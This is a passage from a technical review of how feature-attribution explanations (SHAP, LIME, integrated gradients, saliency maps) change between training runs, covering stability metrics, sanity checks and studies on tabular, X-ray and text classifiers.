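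### Summarising many runs

With 100 training runs there are 4,950 pairs to compare. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compare each run with an average instead. They fine-tuned a French language model to tell news reports from opinion pieces, then used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to score every word. Their measure for a text $x$ and $m$ runs is the mean correlation with the mean explanation:

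$$\mathrm{MC}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \rho(a_s, \bar a_{-s})$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across the words of the text, and $\bar a_{-s}$ is an average attribution that excludes run $s$, so that no run is correlated with itself. Bogaert and colleagues hold out a tenth of the runs at a time. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, hold out one run at a time and note that random explanations would score around 0.

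Correlations cluster near 1, so Bogaert and colleagues transform each one to $z = \tanh^{-1}\rho$ before averaging. If $\bar z$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the transformed values, a 96% confidence interval extends from $\tanh(\bar z - 2\hat\sigma/\sqrt m)$ to $\tanh(\bar z + 2\hat\sigma/\sqrt m)$. More training runs narrow the interval, but longer texts don't necessarily.

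Correlating one run with the average of the others gives higher numbers than correlating pairs of runs, because averaging removes much of the noise from one side. If every pair of runs has correlation $r$ and all attributions have the same spread, the correlation of one run with the average of many others approaches $\sqrt r$. Under these assumptions, a score of 0.7, which Loncour and colleagues found for some short texts, corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual runs.

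Bogaert and colleagues chose the correlation over an earlier candidate, the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance of the average attribution across words, and the noise is the variance of each word's score across runs, averaged over the words. Suppose four words have average scores of (1, 2, 3, 4) over two runs. If the runs' scores are (2, 3, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 2, 3), both runs rank the words in the same order. If the scores are (2, 1, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 2, 5), the rankings differ. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same in both cases, but the two runs' correlations with the average are both 1 in the first case and 0.60 and 0.87 in the second.

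The correlation does not reflect the two-point difference on every word between the first pair of runs. It also does not show which words vary most. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend the correlation for comparing models or texts, and box plots of each word's scores for studying a single text.

Any measure based on an average can also mislead if the runs fall into distinct groups. In the earlier example with two identical features, one run's attribution was (1.5, 0.5) and the other's was (0.5, 1.5). Their average, (1, 1), matches neither run, and because it ties the two features, rank correlation with it is undefined. Bogaert and colleagues leave open whether such groups exist among their 100 models.

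### Choosing comparable models and inputs

Differences between attributions are most informative when the models perform equally well. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the 100 most accurate, after checking that the best accuracy $a$ and the worst accuracy $b$ in this group did not differ significantly. Their test statistic for $t$ test texts is

$$z = \frac{|a - b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

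and they accept the group if $z$ is at most 1.96. With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy near 96%, this allows a gap of about 1.2 percentage points.

They also keep only the texts for which all 100 models predict the same class. An attribution usually explains the score of the predicted class. If one model predicts "news" and another "opinion", their attributions explain different scores, and a word that supports one prediction may count against the other. The attributions would then differ because the predictions do, and that difference is visible without an explainer. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, apply the same filter when they alter images, because otherwise a benchmark cannot separate fragile explanations from a sensitive model. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) keeps the cases where models disagree but analyses them separately.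 It calls explanations consistent when they are close for models that agree and clearly further apart for models that disagree.

Keeping only the inputs on which all models agree removes the hard cases, and removes more of them as the number of models grows. If each of 100 models independently has a 1% chance of predicting differently from the rest on an input, that input is kept only 37% of the time. Published stability figures therefore describe the clearer cases. Explanations may vary more for loan applicants near the decision threshold, who are often the people who most want an explanation.

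### Telling runs apart with a classifier

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured consistency by testing whether a classifier could tell which training run an attribution came from. For each pair of runs they computed attributions for the test images and trained a logistic regression to identify the run from the scores. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier is guessing, and an accuracy of 1 means it can always separate the two runs. With $M_{(a,b)}$ as the accuracy for runs $a$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ as the number of comparisons, consistency is

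$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5|$$

One pair of networks gave an accuracy of 0.975. The distance from guessing is 0.475, twice that is 0.95, and the consistency is 0.05.

The researchers trained several kinds of network and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They also fine-tuned Densenet-121, a large pre-trained image network, on 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs). They retrained each model with a different random seed, order of the training data or dropout rate, and explained the models' predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients. The table gives the SHAP results, with the average classifier accuracy that each consistency score implies.

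| Model | Data | Accuracy on the task | Consistency | Implied accuracy in telling runs apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | 94.1% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 98.1% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 99.4% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | 99.1% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Densenet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
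| Ensemble of three Densenets | Chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 | 0.83 |

Integrated gradients gave lower scores, 0.17 for Densenet-121 and 0 for the convolutional network. The paper's abstract contrasts a consistency of about 33% for deep networks with 94% for support vector machines, but these figures come from different datasets, and Watson and colleagues did not train a support vector machine on the X-rays. On MNIST, where the comparison is fair, the networks scored between 0 and 0.22.

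The support vector machine's high score is expected in theory. Its training problem has a single best solution, so the seed and the data order have little effect on the trained model. The support vector machine also serves as a control, because it should have scored poorly too if SHAP's own sampling noise had made the runs separable.

A small disagreement can produce a low consistency score, because the classifier can exploit any regular difference between the runs. Suppose the scores of MNIST's 784 pixels vary independently from image to image, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the second run scores every pixel $s/7$ higher than the first. For any one image, the two attributions have a correlation of exactly 1 and rank the pixels identically. But by adding up the 784 pixel scores, a classifier can identify the run with accuracy $\Phi(\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac17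 \cdot \sqrt{784}) = \Phi(2) = 0.977$, with $\Phi$ as before. The consistency is 0.05, the same as for the real pair above.

A high score can also mislead, because the classifier has no information about which two attributions belong to the same image. Suppose the second run produced the same attributions as the first but assigned each to a different image. The two collections would be identical, so the classifier could do no better than chance and consistency would be 1, even though the two explanations of any given image would be unrelated. Watson and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores the pairing too because it compares whole distributions. For different MNIST networks, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

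The experiment is good evidence that retraining detectably changes a network's attributions, but it does not measure how much the explanation of a particular X-ray would change. A paired measure such as top-k overlap is better suited to that.

### Separating the model's seed from the explainer's seed

Papers use "stability" to mean several different things. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), for instance, averages the correlation over ten explanations of the same prediction by the same model, which measures only the variation caused by the explainer's random draws. When a study changes the model's seed and the explainer's seed together, its figures mix both sources of variation.

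Let $\phi$ be the score of one feature for one input, $M$ the model's seed and $R$ the explainer's seed. The law of total variance splits the variance of $\phi$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid M]\big) + \mathbb{E}_M\big(\mathrm{Var}[\phi \mid M]\big)$$

The first part of the score's variance, the learner variance, is how much the score changes between training runs once the explainer's randomness has been averaged out. It is estimation error when the attribution is meant to describe the world. The second part is the explainer's noise on a typical model, which shrinks as the explainer draws more samples.

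A crossed design can estimate both. The researcher trains $m$ models and runs the explainer on every model with the same $r$ seeds, which gives an $m \times r$ grid of scores $\phi_{ij}$ for each feature and input. The grid also allows a finer split:

$$\phi_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\phi) = V_M + V_R + V_{MR}$$

$V_M$, the variance of the model effects $\alpha_i$, is the learner variance. $V_R$ comes from explainer seeds that raise or lower the score in all models alike, for example because they sample the same sets of features. $V_{MR}$ comes from seeds whose effect differs between models. The estimates take two steps:

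1. From each score, subtract its model's average and its seed's average, and add the overall average. The sum of the squares of these residuals, divided by $(m-1)(r-1)$, estimates $V_{MR}$.
2. Compute the variance of the $m$ model averages, and subtract $V_{MR}/r$. The result estimates $V_M$. The same step with the roles of models and seeds exchanged gives $V_R$.

Changing one seed at a time takes less computation but cannot isolate the interaction. If $V_M = 0.04$, $V_R = 0.01$ and $V_{MR} = 0.03$, the total variance is 0.08. Changing only the model's seed gives a variance of 0.07, and changing only the explainer's seed gives 0.04. These add up to more than the total because both include the interaction. For a deterministic explainer, such as the input gradient or integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, $V_R$ and $V_{MR}$ are zero and one explanation per model is enough.

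Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately. The models were recurrent neural networks that used students' click records to predict whether they would pass an online course. For each of four courses, with between 452 and 5,643 students, Swamy and collaborators trained five models with different seeds and explained their predictions for 100 students. They then ran the explainer with five seeds on the most accurate model. The explainer was a counterfactual method, which searches for the smallest change to a student's behaviour that would alter the prediction and scores each feature by the change required.

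The feature scores depended far more on the model's seed than on the explainer's seed, which changed them little and in two courses hardly at all. The scores varied widely among the five models of each course, even though the models had very similar accuracy. In a course on signal processing, the total time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one model and 0.00 in another.

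Both seeds caused considerable variation in the LIME and SHAP explanations, as expected of methods that rely on random samples. The study's extension to two smaller classroom courses is harder to interpret. Balanced accuracy in these courses was only 0.67 and 0.60, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.09 between seeds, so the models were not equally good.

The study plots the spreads but does not report variance components. It also tested the explainer's seeds on only one model per course, and that model may not be typical, since the number of samples that LIME and Kernel SHAP need varies between networks. For the counterfactual method, the two seeds differ so much in their effects that a crossed design would probably give the same result. For LIME and SHAP, we cannot tell from this study which seed matters more.

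Which model has the most stable explanations can also depend on the explainer, so a stability score should be reported with the name of the explainer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* describes three chest X-ray networks that all classified almost perfectly. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations when the heat maps were made with LayerCAM, but its score fell by 17.3% with Grad-CAM++, another heat-map method, and DenseNet201 ranked first.

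### Explanations that ignore the model

Users want explanations to be stable. Swamy interviewed 15 education specialists, who rated the importance of consistent explanations between 3.7 and 4.8 out of 5, depending on the setting. Their trust in models fell as the models' explanations diverged, but their trust in human teaching assistants who disagreed in the same way did not.

But an edge detector marks the sharp transitions in an image and ignores the model's weights, so it would be perfectly stable too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that its output closely resembles some popular attribution maps. They proposed two tests for whether an explainer depends on what the network has learned.

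The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the attributions before and after. The second compares the attributions for a network trained on the true labels with those for a network trained on shuffled labels. An explainer fails either test if the attributions are highly similar. In the second test, similar attributions reveal nothing about how images relate to labels, because the network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise its training examples.

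Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on ImageNet, MNIST and a set of clothing images. The input gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of the bird in a photograph after the researchers had randomised many layers, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

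The distinction between signed and absolute scores came out of an earlier dispute. In a shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had used rank correlation to argue that random and trained networks receive similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that for integrated gradients this was largely an artefact. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero from any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Once the signs are gone, these shared zeros all take the lowest rank in both attributions. If a share $z$ of the features is zero in both and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

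$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

This is 0.86 for $z = 0.5$, in line with the simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, and 0.98 for $z = 0.8$. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the input, because integrated gradients multiply each accumulated gradient by the pixel's brightness. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image had a correlation of 0.42. The same artefact would affect a comparison of two training runs, where a correlation of 0.98 between absolute scores could be due entirely to a black background.

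Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good explanation of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too. Similar maps for the two networks therefore do not show that the explainer ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks designed to avoid this problem, including one in which a network had to identify an object, such as an espresso, shown next to a second image, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both images for the random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

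Their experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but the evidence is mostly example images. It does not resolve the practical concern that, on ordinary photographs, the method's maps are almost the same for a trained network and a random one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued against using the randomization test to rank explanation methods. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the test, but they beat gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, when the researchers blurred the highest-scored parts of an image and measured the effect on the prediction. The researchers give two reasons for this conflict.

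One reason is that a method that returned random noise would get one of the best possible results. They prove that the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, is close to its minimum when the maps are uncorrelated, and input gradients of deep networks are themselves noisy. The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. A pixel that the lower layers ignore still has no influence, and strongly active units probably still dominate the output. For two equally large groups of units, one with activations ten times as strong as the other's, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

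Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, but recommend using it only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation at all, not to compare methods that pass. Recent work mostly follows them. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. Its results also depend heavily on the similarity measure. After the last three layers of a network were randomised, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism, though it still ranks absolute scores.

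The test can also give studies of retraining a better reference point than chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, compares the trained network's attributions with those of five randomised networks, and compares both sets with the input. These comparisons measure the similarity that comes from the input and the architecture alone. If attributions from two trained runs had a correlation of 0.90, and those from a trained and a random network had a correlation of 0.85, very little of the agreement between the runs would reflect what they had learned.

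## How much attributions change between training runs

Most studies of this variation train the same network architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They cover tabular data, photographs, X-rays and text. Other studies change the type of model or the training data, so their results also reflect the analyst's choices.

### Initialisation, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues compared attributions within each of their pools of 100 networks. They used networks with two hidden layers for three tabular datasets: ISOLET (617 acoustic features), scanned handwritten digits (64 features) and Waveform (21 features). For two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-20, a convolutional network. For each input, they took every pair of networks in the empirical Rashomon set that predicted the same class and computed the top-k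 overlap between their attributions, with k between 5% and 25% of the features. They did this for input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation.

On the tabular datasets, attributions generally overlapped least when the networks' initial weights differed. Networks that differed only in batch order or only in dropout shared more of their top features, while networks that differed in all three agreed about as little as those that differed only in initial weights. The pattern was similar for all four explainers. Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps but don't tabulate them, so the ranking of the three sources is clearer than the size of the differences between them. The ranking fits the linear regression example, in which the initial weights affected the attributions but the batch order did not.

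Different initial weights also made accuracy vary the most. On ISOLET the standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for dropout (at a batch size of 32), so fewer networks came within a fixed margin of the best one's accuracy. Yet the networks in this smaller Rashomon set disagreed most, in both predictions and attributions. The number of good models that training produces is therefore a poor measure of how much their explanations vary.

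On the images, the effects of the three sources differed much less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features in every run. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% of an image contains about 307 values. But the overlap expected by chance stays at 10% however many features there are. A black background can raise it. If half of a clothing image is black and integrated gradients use a black baseline, only the other pixels get nonzero scores, so two unrelated attributions will share about 20% of their top 10%.

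Apicella and colleagues caution that they used different architectures for tables and images, so they can't say whether the architecture or the type of data explains the contrast. The learning rate also differed, at 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images, with the same weight decay. In a linear model, a higher learning rate makes weight decay remove the leftover part of the initial weights faster. With their momentum setting and a constant learning rate, about 98% of this part would survive 100 epochs on ISOLET in batches of 32. On CIFAR-10, less than a millionth would survive. Neither network is linear, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the learning rate could be one reason why initialisation mattered less on images.

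### Networks that differ only in their initial weights

Müller and colleagues varied only the initial weights and held everything else fixed, including the order of the data. Besides the networks for dry beans and breast tumours, they trained 100 networks on Ionosphere, a set of radar signals, and 20 recurrent networks on AG News, a set of short news texts. They kept every network whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

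| Dataset | Networks kept | Mean accuracy | Mean distance between outputs (0 to 1) | Top features compared | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 99 | 89% | 0.021 | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |
| Breast tumours | 100 | 95% | 0.002 | 8 of 30 | 0.27 |
| Ionosphere | 51 | 86% | 0.010 | 8 of 34 | 0.24 |
| AG News | 20 | 91% | 0.032 | 11 of about 43 | 0.26 |

They explained the predictions with input gradients, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. For each pair of networks, they measured the share of top features that the two attributions did not have in common, and a stricter version that counted a feature as common only if its sign also matched. They also measured the Euclidean distance between the two attributions, with and without signs.

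In nearly every combination of dataset and explainer, a large share of the top features differed between two networks, and this share varied widely from pair to pair. Requiring the features' signs to match as well raised this share noticeably in about half of the cases. The Euclidean distances often did not follow the same pattern. For example, they were small and varied little for the gradient methods on the simpler tabular datasets.

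The small distances are weak evidence of agreement. Müller and colleagues took gradients of the output probability, and with two classes this gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. The factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Confident networks therefore have small gradients, and the distance between two small gradients is small even if they rank the features quite differently. The top-k results matter more to a reader who wants to know which features an explanation would rank highest.

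Kernel SHAP and LIME produced a wide range of distances between networks, but Müller and colleagues still think these methods are the most likely to give roughly consistent explanations when a company replaces one model with another. Their Euclidean results can't confirm this, because they divided the distances for Kernel SHAP and LIME by the largest one observed but left most of the gradient distances unscaled. On AG News, some of the distance between networks also came from sampling noise rather than training. Even with 300 samples, two Kernel SHAP attributions of the same prediction by the same network were 0.95 apart on average.

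Spieker and colleagues also compared runs with different seeds, separately for decision-tree models and graph neural networks. They ranked just over 40 features of each driving scene by absolute SHAP value and measured agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages $1/m$ for $m$ unrelated ones. The 100 tree models scored 0.32 overall and 0.40 on scenes they predicted correctly. The 32 graph networks scored 0.07 overall and 0.14 on correctly predicted scenes, compared with an average of 0.03 for unrelated rankings. The tree models classified pairs of objects while the graph networks classified whole scenes, so the type of model may not be the only reason for the gap.

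Agreement about the most influential features looked better, but the scores are little evidence of real agreement. Kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, was between 0.6 and 0.9, which Spieker and colleagues call reassuring. Their version of kappa assumes that two models agree about a feature half the time by chance. When only a few features count as important, unrelated models agree much more often than that, because both leave out most of the features. With $k$ important features out of $d$, unrelated rankings give a kappa of $(1 - 2k/d)^2$. For 42 features, this is 0.91 for the top feature alone and 0.58 for the top five.

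### Repeated training on X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the image network InceptionV3 twice to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and twice to detect pneumonia. Each run started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and used between 8,600 and 12,100 chest X-rays. For each condition, they compared the two runs' heat maps from eight explainers using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are. As a reference, they compared pairs of networks trained to mark the location of the abnormality.

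| Output compared between two runs | SSIM, pneumothorax | SSIM, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI (the most similar of the eight explainers) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad (the least similar) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.98 | 0.80 |

XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores regions of the image instead of single pixels, so two maps of the same X-ray probably share many region boundaries. It also failed the randomization test on both tasks. After Arun and colleagues randomized all the weights, its maps were still at least as similar to the originals as maps of two different X-rays are to each other. Part of XRAI's repeatability therefore comes from the image rather than from what the two networks learned.

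Arun and colleagues set 0.5 as the lowest acceptable similarity because it is the midpoint of the scale. This threshold is arbitrary, and SSIM penalises fine-grained noise, so gradient maps can score poorly even when they mark the same part of the lung. Only guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, exceeded 0.5 and passed the randomization test on both tasks.

The locating networks are only partly comparable with the explainers, because the networks' maps are predictions learned from outlines or boxes around real abnormalities. Two such networks agree for the same reason that two good classifiers agree on labels. Arun and colleagues reasonably recommend these networks for finding abnormalities, but the networks' maps don't explain what a separate classifier relied on. Each SSIM figure for an explainer also comes from a single pair of runs, so another pair might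 give a different result.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) examined why the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often highlight parts of an image that carry no information about the label. One possible reason was randomness left over from the initial weights, but the experiments suggested that it has little influence on the gradients after training. This fits the weak effect of initialisation that Apicella and colleagues found on images. Retrained image networks may still have different gradients, since the data order and dropout also change from run to run. Watson and colleagues, for example, could usually tell retrained image networks apart by their attributions.

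### Text classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with ten seeds each. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. The pattern was similar for gradients, LIME and attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of a text. They repeated the attention experiments with 100 seeds and got similar results.

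How much attributions varied between seeds depended strongly on the dataset. The variation was low for single sentences from film reviews, which averaged 19 words, and highest for hospital records labelled for diabetes, which averaged 1,858. Length alone can't explain this, because records labelled for anaemia were longer still but their attributions varied less. Differences in accuracy between seeds may have contributed. The convolutional networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points on the diabetes records but only about 1 point on the other two datasets, and Madhyastha and Jain did not limit the comparison to equally accurate networks.

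More recent text classifiers add a few classification layers to a pre-trained encoder, a language model that turns a text into vectors. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compares two such models for each of 16 combinations of four encoders and four datasets. The two models differed only in the initial weights of the added layers. The researchers also made an "untrained" model by putting random layers on top of the first model's encoder. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the top quarter of the words, on texts for which the two trained models predicted the same class. Two random rankings would score about 0.14.

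| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

At an index of 0.65, about one highlighted word in five would change after retraining. For integrated gradients, more than one in four would change. Results for single combinations ranged from 0.35 to 0.82.

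With the gradient methods, the attributions of two trained models were hardly more alike than those of a trained and an untrained model. Zafar and colleagues regard this as a failure of the explainers, but the design makes it less surprising, because the untrained model shared its encoder with the first trained model, and the encoder does most of the processing. The researchers also reduced each word's gradient to its length, which removes the sign. Kernel SHAP did separate the trained layers from the random ones. Its index was at least 0.25 higher for the two trained models in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the other, RoBERTa on film reviews, it was 0.35 lower.

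*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) repeated the test with four initialisations and a score based on attention weights. With ordinary training, the Jaccard index ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 over the six pairs of models, so two models shared only about 50–60% of their top words. Training designed to make the explanations more robust raised the range to 0.41–0.56.

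The largest experiments used CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it 200 times to tell news reports from opinion pieces, using 8,000 articles. The random seed determined the initial weights of the classification layers, the order of the articles and the dropout patterns. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which adds no sampling noise. The accuracy of the best 100 models ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%.

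They then examined two news texts of about 50 words each that all the models classified the same way. For each text, they joined the word scores from 50 models into one list, did the same for the other 50, and correlated the two lists. This correlation, which is close to the average correlation between two runs, was 0.15 for the first text (bootstrap interval 0.07–0.23) and 0.42 for the second (0.35–0.49). Two texts are too few to estimate a typical value, but they show that stability can differ greatly between inputs to the same models.

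The differences were also easy to see in the explanations for a report about a parliamentary motion. The models with seeds 1 and 2 gave the most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the model with seed 3 emphasised nouns for political actors, such as the parties, the government and the European Union. All three classified the report correctly. A reader who saw only the third explanation might conclude that the model recognises news by its subject matter, while the other two explanations point to style.

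Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the writing, such as the proportion of adjectives. Like a support vector machine, it has a single best solution, so every run gave the same explanations. The regression's accuracy was 88.9%, about 7 percentage points below that of the best CamemBERT models.

### Changing the type of model or the training data

*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) examines whether explanations converge as the amount of data grows. The study used different types of model rather than retraining one model with new seeds. On each of five tabular datasets, the researchers tried 17 types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, and kept the three that predicted best. They trained these on samples of increasing size, starting with 16 examples, and explained them with SHAP.

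They measured two kinds of agreement. The first was between versions of one model trained on different parts of the sample in ten-fold cross-validation. The second was between each model and a consensus, defined as the average absolute SHAP values of all the models at the largest sample size. The table gives the rank correlation of each kind of agreement with sample size. An asterisk marks correlations that remain significant at the 5% level after correction for testing five datasets.

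| Dataset | Agreement between versions of one model | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 0.89* | 0.77* |
| Diabetes | 0.46 | 0.86* |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.41 | 0.88* |
| German credit | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Student | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Poiret and colleagues conclude that explanations converge with more data and that those from fewer than 128 examples vary too much to trust. The evidence for convergence is mixed. After the correction, agreement between versions of one model rose significantly on only one dataset. Agreement with the consensus rose on three, but part of that increase is automatic because the consensus consists of the models trained on the largest samples.

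The two exceptions have different causes. On the Student data, the models predicted well and agreed closely from the start, so there was little room for improvement. On the German credit data, none of the models predicted much better than chance. Their agreement was high with very few examples, fell as the sample grew and then rose again, so agreement alone would have been a misleading sign of reliability.

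More data should help a model separate correlated features, though not features that are always identical. Poiret and colleagues tested no neural networks, so we can't tell from their results whether more data also reduces the variation caused by initial weights.

Arun and colleagues compared the effect of retraining a network with the effect of changing its architecture. They trained InceptionV3 twice and also trained DenseNet121 on the same X-rays. For pneumonia, all eight explainers gave less similar maps across the two architectures than across the two InceptionV3 runs. XRAI's similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.75 and SmoothGrad's from 0.27 to 0.18. For pneumothorax, most explainers followed the same pattern, but SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients gave more similar maps across architectures. Figures from studies that change the model type will therefore usually overstate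 the effect of the seed.

### What makes explanations more or less stable

The clearest evidence comes from Loncour and colleagues, who controlled what determined the class. They generated 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differed in one word, "John" or "James". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English language model, with 200 seeds and selected 100 equivalent models, all with 100% accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave a high score only to the name, and each run's explanation had a correlation close to 1 with the average of the others. Shuffling the words in every sentence lowered the correlation slightly.

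They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence of "John" separated the classes. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but in the class without "John" the correlation fell to about 0.7. The explainer can only score words that are in the text, and no word in these sentences was evidence for the class. It tended to assign relevance to the beginning and end of the sentence and to the words around the replaced name. On this scale, the CamemBERT correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 would be about 0.39 and 0.65. An ordinary news text can therefore have a less stable explanation than a sentence with no positive evidence for its class.

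Real texts often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Zafar and colleagues suggest that several words in a review may each be enough to reveal that the reviewer liked the film. A network can then rely on any of them, as it can with correlated columns in a table. Loncour and colleagues found that the stability of explanations differed significantly between a classifier of astrophysics and mathematics abstracts, which was 99.8% accurate, and the French news classifier, which was about 96% accurate. They give a similar reason, attributing the difference to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts. The tasks also differed in language, text length and base model, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with names.

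Larger units of explanation tend to be more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score whole sentences instead of words and found more overlap between two initialisations in 8 of 12 comparisons. With BERT on film reviews, the two models had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. If "superb" scores highest in one run and "acting" in another, but both are in the same sentence, scoring by sentence removes the difference. Some of the gain comes simply from having fewer units to match. A review of eight sentences has only two in its top quarter, so an exact match is much more likely than with hundreds of words. Sentence scores also give the reader less detail about what the model relied on.

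Smaller encoders had more stable explanations in experiments by Zafar and colleagues. Averaged over four datasets and four explainers, the Jaccard index between two trained models' explanations was 0.74 for DistilBERT and 0.63 for BERT, the larger model from which it derives. It was 0.66 for DistilRoBERTa and 0.54 for RoBERTa. On each dataset, the smaller encoder's accuracy was within one percentage point of its larger counterpart's. DistilBERT had a higher Jaccard index than BERT in all 16 combinations of dataset and explainer, but this result comes from only four pairs of models for each encoder, so more runs are needed to confirm it.

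Matching the models more closely on accuracy makes the comparison fairer but does not make their explanations agree. When Bogaert and colleagues narrowed their 200 CamemBERT models to the 50 with the most similar accuracy, the accuracy range shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. The correlations for the two texts changed from 0.15 and 0.39 to 0.12 and 0.34, well within the margin of error. Apicella and colleagues also found that on images the overlap hardly depended on how close to the best model a network had to be.

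Poiret and colleagues suggest that starting from a pre-trained network could make explanations more similar across runs, because the runs no longer begin from unrelated weights. The CamemBERT results show that a shared start is not enough to make explanations agree, since all 200 models began with the same encoder and differed only through randomness in fine-tuning. None of these text studies pre-trained the encoder again with a new seed, which takes about 13 days, compared with four minutes for an epoch of fine-tuning. Doing so would probably add further variation. The studies also explain classifiers' labels, so their figures do not apply directly to models that generate text.

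## Variation in counterfactuals, influential training examples and internal features

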